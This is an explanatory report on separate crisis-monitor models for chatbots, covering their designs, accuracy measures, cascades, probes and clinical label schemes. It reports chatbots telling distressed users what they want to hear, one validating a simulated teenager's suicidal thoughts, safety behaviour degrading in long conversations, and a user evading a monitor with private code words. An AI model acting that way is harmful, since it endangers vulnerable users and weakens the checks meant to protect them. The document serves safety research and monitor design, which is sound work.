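# Using separate monitor models to catch crisis conversations in real time

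## What a crisis monitor is and how its accuracy is measured

A crisis monitor is a classifier or AI model that checks conversations between a person and a chatbot for signs of suicide risk, self-harm, psychosis or danger to someone else. It runs separately from the primary model, which writes the chatbot's replies. When the monitor flags a conversation, software or people act on the flag, for instance by showing the user a helpline. Developers build monitors because chatbots have a very large number of users, and a small share of them are in crisis at any given time. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people, according to the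 Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

Suppose a restaurant worker, Dana, asks a chatbot to help her write an email telling her manager that she will miss a shift. A few messages later she adds, "keep it short, I won't be around much longer anyway." The primary model reads the whole conversation and drafts a reply, perhaps a shorter email with a kind sentence on top. The monitor, which may be a small classifier or a full language model, also reads the message, perhaps with some earlier ones, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the text suggests a crisis. If the score is 0.83 and the operator has set a threshold of 0.60, the monitor raises a flag and the app shows a banner with a helpline number beside the reply, regardless of what the primary model wrote. If Dana had typed "this job is killing me" instead, the score might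 have been 0.05, and she would have seen only the email.

Anthropic describes a similar arrangement on Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. A small classifier scans active conversations for potential suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, the user sees a banner with helplines for their country. Ash, a mental health chatbot, separates the monitor from the primary model more strictly. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that Ash's monitor reads the user's text but has no access to the primary model's output, and that only the monitor triggers the banner. A confirmed flag also triggers closer checks on the primary model's replies for up to five turns.

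### What a monitor is easily confused with

Dana's chatbot might have picked up her remark by itself and asked whether she was safe. Developers shape this behaviour in the primary model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers during training. Many published safety scores for chatbots measure only this behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky single messages and in 86% of longer scenarios. Those figures measure the model's own replies, not how often the banner appears when it should. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) also measures only the models' replies, because it tested six recent models directly, without the safety classifiers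 that a consumer app may add.

A content filter is built more like a monitor, since it too is often a small separate classifier, but it sorts text by forbidden topic. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that such filters may treat a remark about someone else's self-harm, or about self-harm years ago, just like a statement of present intent, and may miss early or indirect signs of danger. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) describes a monitor built on a commercial language model. Szoke's team had to replace the cloud provider's default content filter before the model could process conversations about suicide.

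*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares a crisis filter from the health-technology company Verily with two general content filters on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. OpenAI's filter missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages and wrongly flagged one harmless message. NVIDIA's missed 217 and wrongly flagged 220. Verily's missed 9 and wrongly flagged 7. The test somewhat favored Verily's filter, because Verily staff wrote both the filter and the test, and because the general filters did not cover all the same kinds of crisis. The crises were also easy to detect, since 91% were stated outright. Even so, companies should not assume that an off-the-shelf content filter will work as a crisis monitor.

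Clinical risk assessment tries to predict what a person will do, which a flag on Dana's message does not. Farinhas and colleagues call their classifier a "context-sensitive signal detector" and rule out its use for diagnosis. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes an AI model for grading chatbot safety, compares the crisis flag to a smoke alarm because it indicates whether a human should look at the conversation. Prediction is very hard even for people who meet the patient. Peart and colleagues cite figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact. When a developer reports that a monitor catches 99% of crises, this normally means that the monitor agrees with clinicians about what a text shows. Nobody has checked the monitor's flags against what the writers of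 those texts went on to do.

The terms for what a monitor looks for come from clinical practice. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. The screening questions in the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008) start with something less severe, a wish to be dead or to fall asleep and not wake up. Intent means that the person has some intention of acting on suicidal thoughts, and a plan is a way of acting on them that the person has at least partly worked out. *Suicide Risk Assessment and Care Planning*, a guide from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, ranks thoughts with both plan and intent as the most severe. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate harm to one's own body without intent to die. *Psychosis*, a page from the English health trust Oxford Health, defines psychosis as some loss of contact with reality, chiefly through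 hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that are not there) and delusions (such as believing in a conspiracy to harm oneself). Mania involves grandiose ideas and raised energy with little need for sleep, according to the information service Healthdirect, as quoted by the Australian Psychological Society.

### The case for and against a second model

The primary model has other work to do in a conversation, and that work can crowd out the crisis. Peart and colleagues gave models the same five signs of distress either in one message or scattered through 21 turns of help with everyday tasks. GPT-5.5 met the standard that mental health support workers had set in 59% of conversations when the signs came together and in 3% when they came scattered. For Claude Opus 5 the fall was from 97% to 87%. (A monitor that scores one message at a time could well miss scattered signs too, so this is an argument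 for a second model only if that model takes in the whole conversation.)

Another problem is that models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and a model playing a devoted companion is also instructed to stay in character. A separate monitor has no rapport to maintain or character to play. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a simulated teenage girl disclosed suicidal thoughts to several chatbots. Gemini 3.1 Pro later relabelled her wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions. Grok 4.3 gave her crisis lines but also validated her suicidal thoughts. A model may also continue in the same vein once a conversation has gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time when Anthropic had it continue older conversations in which an earlier model may have been too agreeable.

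OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might give a hotline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) later reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in the company's long-conversation tests on suicide and self-harm. The updates include a second model that writes short factual notes on earlier warning signs for the primary model to use.

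A primary model may recognise distress and still do too little about it. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. A banner supplies the missing referral automatically.

Perhaps the strongest argument for a separate monitor is that developers can test and change it without retraining the chatbot. Because it has one narrow output, they can run it over thousands of labelled messages, adjust its threshold, or replace it with a better one. Szoke adds a therapeutic reason, which is that if the only safeguard is a strict filter inside the chatbot, a depressed person who voices hopelessness gets a list of resources and no chance to talk it through. With a separate monitor, the chatbot can continue the conversation while the monitor checks for signs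 of crisis. He also cites the view that a system cannot be its own safety monitor, since users can prompt a model into ignoring its safety training.

A monitor often has less information than the primary model. Stamatis and colleagues report that one Ash user explained a private code for self-harm and suicidal thoughts and later wrote only in the code. The monitor did not flag these messages, but the primary model identified the code and offered crisis resources. Monitors also make plain mistakes. OpenAI admitted that its systems had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was. Even when a monitor flags a conversation, the only result may be a banner displayed next to whatever harmful text the primary model has written. False alarms also do damage. Farinhas and colleagues warn that needless escalation can make people less willing to disclose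 anything.

The best evidence for keeping both layers comes from an audit of 20,000 real Ash conversations. Clinicians confirmed that the monitor had missed 80 conversations involving suicide risk or self-injury. The primary model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. In the other three, all about self-injury, neither the monitor nor the primary model offered crisis help, which makes them end-to-end misses. Ash's primary model was specially trained for these conversations, though, and a general chatbot might have offered help in far fewer of the conversations the monitor missed.

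### How to score a monitor

Scoring starts with a reference label for each case, which is a judgement, usually by clinicians, of whether the case shows a real crisis. Researchers then compare the flags with the labels. Take 1,000 invented conversations, 20 of them real crises:

| | Real crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises a flag | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Monitor raises no flag | 2 | 931 | 933 |
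| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real crises that the monitor flags, which in the table is 18 of 20, or 90%. The other 10% is the false-negative rate. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor leaves unflagged, here 931 of 980, or 95%. The other 5% is the false-positive rate. Reviewers who answer the flags will care more about the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are real crises. Here it is 18 of 67, about 27%, so a reviewer opens nearly three harmless conversations for every real crisis.

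That low figure comes mostly from the base rate, the share of examined cases that are crises (2% in the table). Verily's filter had a positive predictive value above 99% when half of the test messages were crises, but Nelson and colleagues projected that the same filter's value would fall to 72% at a base rate of 2%. Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor gets right, is nearly worthless here because a monitor that never raised a flag would score 98%, higher than the 94.9% in the table.

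Lowering the threshold catches more crises but also raises more false alarms. With a low threshold, the monitor in the table might catch 19 of the 20 crises but flag 98 harmless conversations. A higher threshold might reduce those false alarms to 10 but catch only 15 crises. Which is better depends on what follows a flag, since an unneeded banner harms a user far less than an unneeded visit from the police. Language models that answer only yes or no also vary in how readily they flag, much as if their thresholds differed. In *aipsy-judge*, three models checked the same 3,000 items for crises and disagreed on only 6.8%, yet Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%.

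The number of clinicians available to review conversations can also determine where the flagging threshold is set. To find what Ash's monitor had missed, Stamatis and colleagues ran a separate language model four times over each conversation. At first they sent clinicians every conversation that the monitor had not flagged but this auditing model had flagged at least once. That produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so the team began requiring three flags out of four. They then tested the stricter threshold on 600 randomly chosen conversations, which clinicians labelled without seeing the flags. The clinicians found 6 real cases. The auditing model had flagged all 6, plus 5 harmless conversations, for a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%. Because there were only 6 cases, however, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity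 extends down to 54%.

Percentages also depend on what the researchers count. Nelson and colleagues scored single messages. Szoke scored whole conversations, and his monitor caught every one in which the user indicated thoughts of self-harm. Because the units differ, nobody can rank the two systems on those results. In the test set that Farinhas and colleagues built, clinicians labelled 3.7% of the user's turns as unsafe, but 25.4% of the conversations contained at least one such turn. That works out at about 42 turns in 17 conversations. A monitor that caught one unsafe turn in each of the 17 and missed the other 25 would have a sensitivity of 100% by conversation and 40% by turn. Scoring by conversation also raises the false alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and the errors are independent, about 16% of harmless conversations with 17 user turns will contain a false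 flag.

Rates counted by user differ from rates counted by message because one person may send hundreds of mostly ordinary messages in a week. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of weekly users but in 0.01% of messages. For suicide, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the definitions also differ. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without intent.

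## How crisis monitors are built

The cheapest monitor is a list of words and phrases. Software checks each message against the list and flags any match, so the score is either 1 or 0. A list that contains "killing" would flag Dana's "this job is killing me" but miss "I won't be around much longer anyway", which has no alarming word in it. A longer list catches more phrasings, but only those that somebody thought of beforehand, and it sets off more false alarms. Szoke argues that monitors have to go beyond keywords because people often express suicidal thoughts through metaphor or hints.

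Regression on word counts replaces the keyword list with weights learned from labelled examples. Software counts how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in a message, usually scaling the counts so that rare words matter more than common ones (TF-IDF). If xᵢ is the adjusted count of word i, the score is σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible. "Hopeless" would probably get a large positive weight and "shift" one near zero. Such a model takes very little computing power to run, and a reviewer can look up which words produced a flag. But it ignores word order, so "I want to live, not die" and "I want to die, not live" get the same score. At least one telehealth company has used a keyword filter followed by such a regression.

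### Encoders and embeddings

A text encoder is a small neural network, often a type called BERT, that converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. "Killing" gets different numbers in "killing time" and in "this job is killing me". To turn an encoder into a monitor, developers add a final layer that outputs a crisis probability, then fine-tune the whole network by training it further on labelled messages. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes several BERT-based detectors, including one for Portuguese that performed strongly on suicidal ideation. Fine-tuning requires more labelled examples than a regression does. Many encoders can process only a few hundred words at once, so developers have to split long conversations.

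Developers build an embedding classifier without fine-tuning the encoder. They average the encoder's output into a single list of numbers for each message (the embedding) and fit a regression to those numbers. This is quick and works with a few hundred examples. But nobody trained the encoder to separate exhaustion from a wish to be dead, and the regression can only use distinctions the encoder already makes.

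In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested several designs on the same 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist had sorted the posts into four levels, from a passing mention of suicide up to an attempt or imminent danger. The researchers scored each design by F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. The middle column below averages F1 over the four levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. The right-hand column shows F1 for picking out posts at the two more severe levels.

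| Design | F1 over four levels | F1 for severe posts |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts with regression | 0.400 | 0.858 |
| MentalBERT embeddings with regression | 0.487 | 0.818 |
| OpenAI's general moderation service | 0.395 | 0.860 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a clinical prompt | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| Claude Fable 5 with a clinical prompt | 0.520 | 0.773 |

The word-count model picked out severe posts about as well as any other model. The scores on this task are less impressive than they look, because 65% of the posts were severe and a monitor that flagged every post would score 0.79, slightly higher than Claude Fable 5. The word-count model failed at finer distinctions and never assigned the level for passive suicidal thoughts, which had only 54 examples. Every post came from a crisis forum, so an operator can learn little from the comparison about false alarms in ordinary chat. Krishnan and colleagues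 also did not fine-tune an encoder, which might have beaten the embedding classifier.

### Guard models and MindGuard

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to write a safety label instead of a reply. Many have between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading chatbots have. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the label can serve as the monitor's score. General guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard come with broad categories like violence and hate. Some accept new categories through written instructions, but their training data is still based on the original ones.

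Farinhas and colleagues adapted a guard model to crises and released the result, MindGuard, in February 2026. They worked with psychologists to sort user messages into three categories, which were safe, self-harm and harm to others. They separated the two kinds of harm because a clinician has different duties in each case. A suicidal patient calls for risk assessment and safety planning, whereas a threat against an identifiable person, or signs of child abuse, may oblige the clinician to protect or report. The safe category includes painful talk, such as depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma, and figures of speech like "I'm drowning in work".

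Real high-risk conversations are rare, so the team made synthetic ones. They worked with clinical experts to write roughly 300 scenarios, each describing a patient's background, way of talking and how their risk changed, for instance by escalating gradually. GLM-4.6, a model from the company Z.ai, played the patient, and a model tuned for mental health conversations played the therapist. GLM-4.6 then labelled every user message five times, and the team kept the majority label. For each label it had the whole conversation, including later messages that MindGuard would not have in use. This produced 5,812 labelled user turns, 38% of them unsafe. The team used them to fine-tune the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard, an existing guard model.

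To create the test conversations, ten psychologists played patients in chats of about 25 minutes with a therapy model. Three other psychologists labelled the 1,134 user turns in the 67 conversations and marked 3.7% of them as unsafe. With its threshold set to catch 95% of the unsafe turns, MindGuard 8B wrongly flagged 5.4% of the safe ones, and MindGuard 4B wrongly flagged 5.5%. Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged 8.8%, and gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, wrongly flagged 13.3%. The 1B version of Llama Guard wrongly flagged 80%.

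At 95% sensitivity, MindGuard 8B would catch about 40 of the 42 unsafe turns and raise about 59 false flags, compared with 96 for Llama Guard 3 8B. The gain is modest and based on very few unsafe turns. It also depends on using the threshold that gives 95% sensitivity. The researchers could find that threshold from the test data, but an operator has to pick one before knowing which turns are unsafe.

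Farinhas and colleagues also tested whether a monitor improves the chatbot's behaviour. A simulated patient started with everyday worries, such as stress at work, and brought up a crisis at a preset point. If the monitor raised a flag, the chatbot received an instruction to intervene. The team ran 145 scripts five times each. Without a monitor, the chatbot, GLM-4.6, did not address the crisis in 25.1% of conversations. Adding the 4B monitor reduced this by 70%, to 7.6%, while the best general guard model reduced it by 44%. The chatbot engaged with the crisis in a harmful way in 13.7% of conversations without a monitor and 3.3% with the 4B monitor.

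The simulation probably favours MindGuard, because GLM-4.6 labelled MindGuard's training data and also judged the outcomes. A monitor trained on one model's labels should do well when the same model is the judge. The psychologists' test set does not have this problem, and MindGuard also performed best there, though only slightly better than Llama Guard 3 8B.

### General models with a clinical prompt

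Developers can use a general model as a monitor without training it. They write instructions that define a crisis, attach the conversation, and ask for a label. This makes the monitor easy to change, but each check costs more. Krishnan and colleagues paid $1.05 per 1,000 posts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $7.13 for Claude Fable 5, which was less accurate. At Haiku's price, a service with ten million messages a day would spend about $10,500 a day if its messages were as long as the posts.

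Small changes to a detailed prompt seem to matter little. Three versions of the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by only about 0.02 in F1 over the four levels. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before answering lowered its F1 on the long Reddit posts from 0.562 to 0.435 but raised its accuracy on single sentences written by clinicians from 72% to 77%. The prompted models had an advantage in this study because the same psychiatrist defined the levels, labelled all the posts and wrote the prompt.

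Szoke's monitor, ASTRA, uses a prompt, written by three clinicians, that defines eight kinds of risky behaviour, four by the user and four by a therapy chatbot. GPT-5-Chat read each conversation in full and answered yes or no for each kind. Clinicians wrote the 100 test conversations of about 15 to 60 turns, and made about half of the risky behaviours subtle, such as a user describing life as pointless. Two raters labelled each conversation, and a third settled their disagreements.

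ASTRA detected every conversation in which a user had thoughts of self-harm (sensitivity 1.00, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.00) and raised no false alarms in that category. The interval is wide because only about 21 conversations contained such thoughts. Sensitivity for a chatbot's poor handling of self-harm was 0.74 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.90), or about 6 misses in 23 conversations. Across all eight categories, 22 of the 100 conversations had at least one error.

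Real conversations would probably be harder than these, which therapists invented. The raters worked from the same prompt as GPT-5-Chat, so their agreement partly reflects shared instructions. The model also ran with its usual degree of randomness, so a second run could give different labels. Szoke suggests running a monitor several times and taking the majority answer, and warns that the results do not show that ASTRA is ready for real use.

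Szoke's team had to replace the default content filter on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where ASTRA ran. Such filters are meant to block violent and self-harm content, which a crisis monitor has to read. The default filter might have kept the most explicit conversations from reaching GPT-5-Chat, and an operator would then have received an error message instead of a flag. The team's custom filter let this content through. Krishnan and colleagues switched off Gemini's safety filters for their test.

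A model's safety training can also interfere with its use as a monitor. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that prompted models often refused to classify risky text. They avoided this by supplying two ready-made verdicts and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to them.

### Probes inside the primary model

A probe is a small classifier that reads the primary model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each piece of text. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds and where, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and later used them as safety monitors. The primary model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it uses about a million times less compute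 than a separate language model. But a company normally needs to run the primary model itself to use a probe, because companies that rent a chatbot model usually get only the text.

McKenzie and colleagues preferred the attention probe, which uses the activations aᵢ of each token (a word or part of a word) from one layer of the model. The probe learns two lists of weights. The first, v, gives each token a danger score v·aᵢ, and the second, q, determines how much that score counts. The probe's output is σ(Σ αᵢ(v·aᵢ)), where each αᵢ is proportional to exp(q·aᵢ) and the αᵢ add up to 1. An alarming word therefore has little effect if the probe has learned to give other parts of the message more weight.

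The researchers trained their probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, a broader category than crises, though one test set covered mental health. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%, so neither would be enough as the only safeguard at that setting. Single words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it once the researchers deleted "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the score of a serious message.

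*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) tested probes for self-harm using four small models and two sets of social media posts. It measured how often a probe gave a random self-harm post a higher score than a random other post, where guessing would give 50%. The best probe for each model did so 92% to 97% of the time on one set but only 70% to 82% on the other, which had more figurative language. Most of the missed posts used metaphor, referred to pop culture, or mentioned self-harm in connection with news or the law. False alarms came mainly from posts by mental health campaigners and by people describing someone else's crisis.

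A probe reads the primary model's interpretation of a message, so it may be wrong when that interpretation is wrong. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) used probes to track how a model represented its users' distress. The estimates were higher than human judgements, and the study cautions against treating them as a measure of the person's actual state. A probe could also underestimate distress and miss a crisis if the primary model misinterprets a suicidal remark as a joke.

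Developers also replace their chatbot models often, and may then have to retrain the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests, trained on four models, still worked without changes on later versions trained to imitate a stronger model. The paper does not cover models changed by reinforcement learning alone. It recommends comparing any probe with a classifier that reads only the text, using examples whose wording does not give the answer away. If the text classifier does as well, the probe's only advantage is that it is cheaper to run.

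### User messages, replies or both

MindGuard scores only what the user writes, so it cannot catch a harmful reply. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, runs two separate checks in its chatbot Sonder, one for crises, disordered eating and psychosis in the user's messages, and another for diagnoses, medication advice and inappropriate suggestions in the replies.

ASTRA's results suggest that chatbots' replies are harder to check than users' messages. A monitor can find a user's suicidal thought in the text, even when the user only hints at it. A bad reply may be warm and polite but fail to ask whether the user is safe. To catch that omission, the monitor has to compare the reply with what the chatbot should have written. The evidence is limited, since the two intervals overlap and ASTRA did much better at detecting chatbots' poor handling of threats to other people, with a sensitivity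 of 0.93. Still, an operator who has measured how well a monitor detects crises should not assume that it will catch bad replies equally well.

A monitor that checks a chatbot's replies can also flag them for lacking help they already contain. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to judge replies against four rules written by two trainee clinical psychologists. One rule requires a crisis resource in certain conversations. Of 65 replies that contained the US numbers 988 or 911, the model flagged 55 for lacking a crisis resource. When the researchers asked the same model only whether the reply included one, it found one in 54 of those 55.

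Lyu's team built an alternative that splits the judgement into sixteen factual questions. The model answers fifteen of them, an exact text match checks for the helpline numbers, and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict. A keyword list is better than a large model at finding the numbers because it cannot miss one that is there. However, the system treated any uncertain fact as the worst case, so it blocked 22 of 50 replies in clearly harmless conversations, while the model acting as a judge blocked 4. Lyu and colleagues conclude that their system is not ready for users.

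### How much of the conversation to score

If a user says she won't be around much longer, she could be suicidal or she could have found another job. A monitor that scores each message in isolation can't distinguish the two. MindGuard scores each user message together with everything before it, so an earlier mention of a job offer could clarify what she meant. ASTRA evaluates the conversation as a whole and gives one answer for each category.

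Giving a monitor more context takes more computation and can make signs of risk harder to detect. If a monitor rereads the full history at every message, a conversation of 100 messages means processing 5,050 messages in total, though software can reuse some of the work. Reading only the last ten messages each time reduces this to 955, but may leave out the job offer if it came in the twelfth message. Szoke compares finding a brief sign of risk in a long conversation to looking for a needle in a haystack. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar problem within single messages. Their probe gave a harmful request a lower score when it followed a harmless one about travel plans.

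Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a successor to MindGuard on simulated conversations that five psychologists had labelled. It flagged 92% of the conversations that contained risk but only 57% of the individual risky turns. Much of the difference arises because a conversation can contain several risky turns, and the monitor needs to catch only one. If it has an independent 57% chance of catching each risky turn, it will catch at least one of three 92% of the time. A person who mentions suicide once and then changes the subject gives the monitor only one chance. Sensitivity did not decline in longer conversations, but only 47 of the 400 monitored conversations had 19 turns or more, and none had more than 50.

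### Before, beside or after the reply

The successor to MindGuard finishes its checks before the primary model replies. If it confirms a risk, software adds instructions to the primary model's prompt on how to respond, for instance by acknowledging what the user said and offering a crisis line. Areias and colleagues had psychologists rate conversations without knowing which ones included the monitor, and estimated that it raised the chance of a proportionate safety response from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat. However, every user has to wait for the first check, and users whose messages are flagged have to wait for another.

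A monitor that runs in parallel with the primary model doesn't delay the reply. Both start when the user's message arrives, and the banner appears when the monitor finishes, but by then the chatbot may have written a poor reply. Checking after the conversation ends, as ASTRA did in its test, lets the monitor use all of it. The results can help a clinic decide whom to call or show a developer where the chatbot fails, but they come too late to change what the user read.

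Monitors can also check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, describe guard models that label a reply token by token and can stop it partway. Others wait for the end of each sentence, because judgements on single tokens are unstable. Probes suit live checking because the model computes activations for a given text in the same way whether it is reading or writing it. Developers can therefore train a probe on finished conversations and run it during new ones. Mallagundla and Patel showed that this works for labelling business topics. Nothing in the method is specific to those topics, but they did not test it on crises.

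### One check or a cascade

A cascade uses a monitor that needs little compute to select which cases go to one that needs more. At 95% sensitivity, MindGuard 4B would flag about 9% of the turns in its test set, so a slower second model would have to read only those turns. Ash's monitor also works in two stages.

In the system that Areias and colleagues built, a 4-billion-parameter classifier flags possible crises liberally, and GPT-5-chat then reviews each flag against a written clinical policy. It dismisses flags raised by exaggeration, academic discussion, or accounts of past events without signs of current risk. The review cut the false-positive rate from 10.0% to 1.6% on one public set of single messages, but only from 7.5% to 5.9% on a set of Reddit posts. Sensitivity fell by about one percentage point on both, from 88.8% to 87.7% on the single messages and from 89.0% to 88.1% on the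 Reddit posts.

A second monitor that reviews only the conversations flagged by the first can't catch a crisis that the first one missed. If the first monitor catches 90% of crises and the second confirms 95% of those, the two together catch 85.5%. Developers therefore set the first monitor's threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage.

McKenzie and colleagues used a different rule that can recover some misses. Their probe scored every case, and a language model then scored the ones the probe was least sure about, including some the probe alone would have passed. Those cases received the average of the two scores. This matched the performance of one fine-tuned language model while using that model on only 40% of cases. The researchers counted the probe as least sure when its score was closest to the median, which made sense because half of their test cases were high-stakes.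 In a real chatbot service, crises are rare, so the median message is plainly harmless, and the operator would have to send the language model cases near the flagging threshold instead.

Running several models on every message and taking a majority vote is less promising. When Krishnan and colleagues did this with three prompted models, F1 over the four levels was 0.542, slightly below the 0.562 that Claude Haiku 4.5 reached alone. The two weaker models could outvote the best one even when it was right.

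## What counts as a crisis and how far clinicians agree

A monitor's measured accuracy depends on who wrote the reference labels. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, had four experts and a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, sort the same 206 texts by type of crisis. The model agreed with one expert on 85% of the texts and with another on 64%. A developer who used only the first expert's labels would have reported much higher accuracy than one who used only the second's. Developers may also differ on what a monitor should look for.

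### Three possible targets

One possible target is present distress, meaning that the person is suffering badly now, whether or not anyone is in danger. A panic attack counts. A narrower target is disclosed risk that calls for action now, such as a stated intention to die or a threat against a particular person. A developer could also try to predict future suicidal behaviour, for instance whether the user will attempt suicide within a year. Someone who has calmly decided to die may show little distress, and someone in the middle of a panic attack may be in no danger. Some common cases come out differently under each definition:

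| Case | Present distress | Disclosed risk that calls for action now | Future suicidal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a suicide attempt years ago | Only if the memory is painful now | Not unless the user also has suicidal thoughts now | Relevant, since past self-harm may raise later risk |
| A user wants help with a dark story about suicide | No | Not unless the story seems to be about the user | Says little either way |
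| A user fears that a friend is suicidal | Often, from worry | Perhaps for the friend, not for the user | Says little about the user |
| A user wishes not to wake up tomorrow | Yes | Clinicians may differ | Relevant, but weak evidence by itself |

Published label schemes also differ on how to treat past suicide attempts. The four-level scale that Krishnan and colleagues used for Reddit posts puts both past and imminent attempts at the highest level, which it treats as a psychiatric emergency. MindGuard's scheme counts a past attempt as unsafe only when it is linked to current suicidal thoughts. If a user writes, "I tried to end my life at nineteen, and I'm glad I'm still here," a monitor that doesn't flag the message is correct under MindGuard's scheme but misses an emergency at the highest level of the Reddit scale.

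Worry about a friend falls at the lowest level of the Reddit scale, which requires only making resources available. A passive wish to die falls one level higher and requires safety planning and follow-up. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues put "I wish I didn't exist anymore" in the same category as an explicit plan. MindGuard's scheme is harder to apply to a passive wish to die, because Farinhas and colleagues define the self-harm category as imminent risk but list indirect suicidal thoughts as an example. Anthropic designed its classifier to detect fiction centred on suicide as well. That seems reasonable when the only result is a banner, since some people may describe themselves through a character and a novelist loses little by seeing a helpline number.

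### Published category schemes

Schemes also differ in how much text gets a single label. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots handle high-risk conversations, clinicians rated whole transcripts. CLPsych 2019, a research competition on suicide risk, used one label per person, based on their posting history.

| Scheme | What gets a label | Labels |
|---|---|---|
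| *Between Help and Harm* | One user's text | Suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, risk-taking, no crisis |
| MindGuard | One user message, read with everything before it | Safe, self-harm, harm to others |
| Krishnan and colleagues | One Reddit post | Indicator, ideation, behavior, attempt |
| K-Bench | A whole conversation | A severity level for each of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse |
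| CLPsych 2019 | A user's posting history | No, low, moderate or severe risk |

Neither *Between Help and Harm* nor MindGuard has a category for psychosis. A monitor could therefore score perfectly on both test sets and still miss users with delusions. OpenAI tracks psychosis and mania. It also tracks emotional reliance on the chatbot, which none of the schemes in the table includes.

Some labels rate a post's content rather than the risk to its writer. Krishnan and colleagues point to a Korean dataset that grades how harmful the content is. A monitor trained on such labels could miss a quiet goodbye, which might do readers little harm but suggest that its writer is in great danger. Companies also lack a common definition of a crisis. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that works with AI companies, warns that chatbot products detect and evaluate risk in different and often opaque ways.

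### How language models sorted the texts in *Between Help and Harm*

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues began with about 239,000 texts from 12 public datasets, which included counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic chats. For each conversation, they joined the user's messages into one text and left out the other side. About 0.5% of the texts already had labels, but many were wrong, so the team discarded all the labels. It then drew 206 texts to compare models with experts and another 2,046 for the main test.

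The four experts were members of the research team, with backgrounds in psychology, mental health practice and lived experience. On average, a pair of them chose the same label for about 66% of the texts. Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), corrects the observed agreement (pₒ) for the agreement expected by chance (pₑ). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The experts' average kappa was 0.55, which implies a chance agreement of about 24%.

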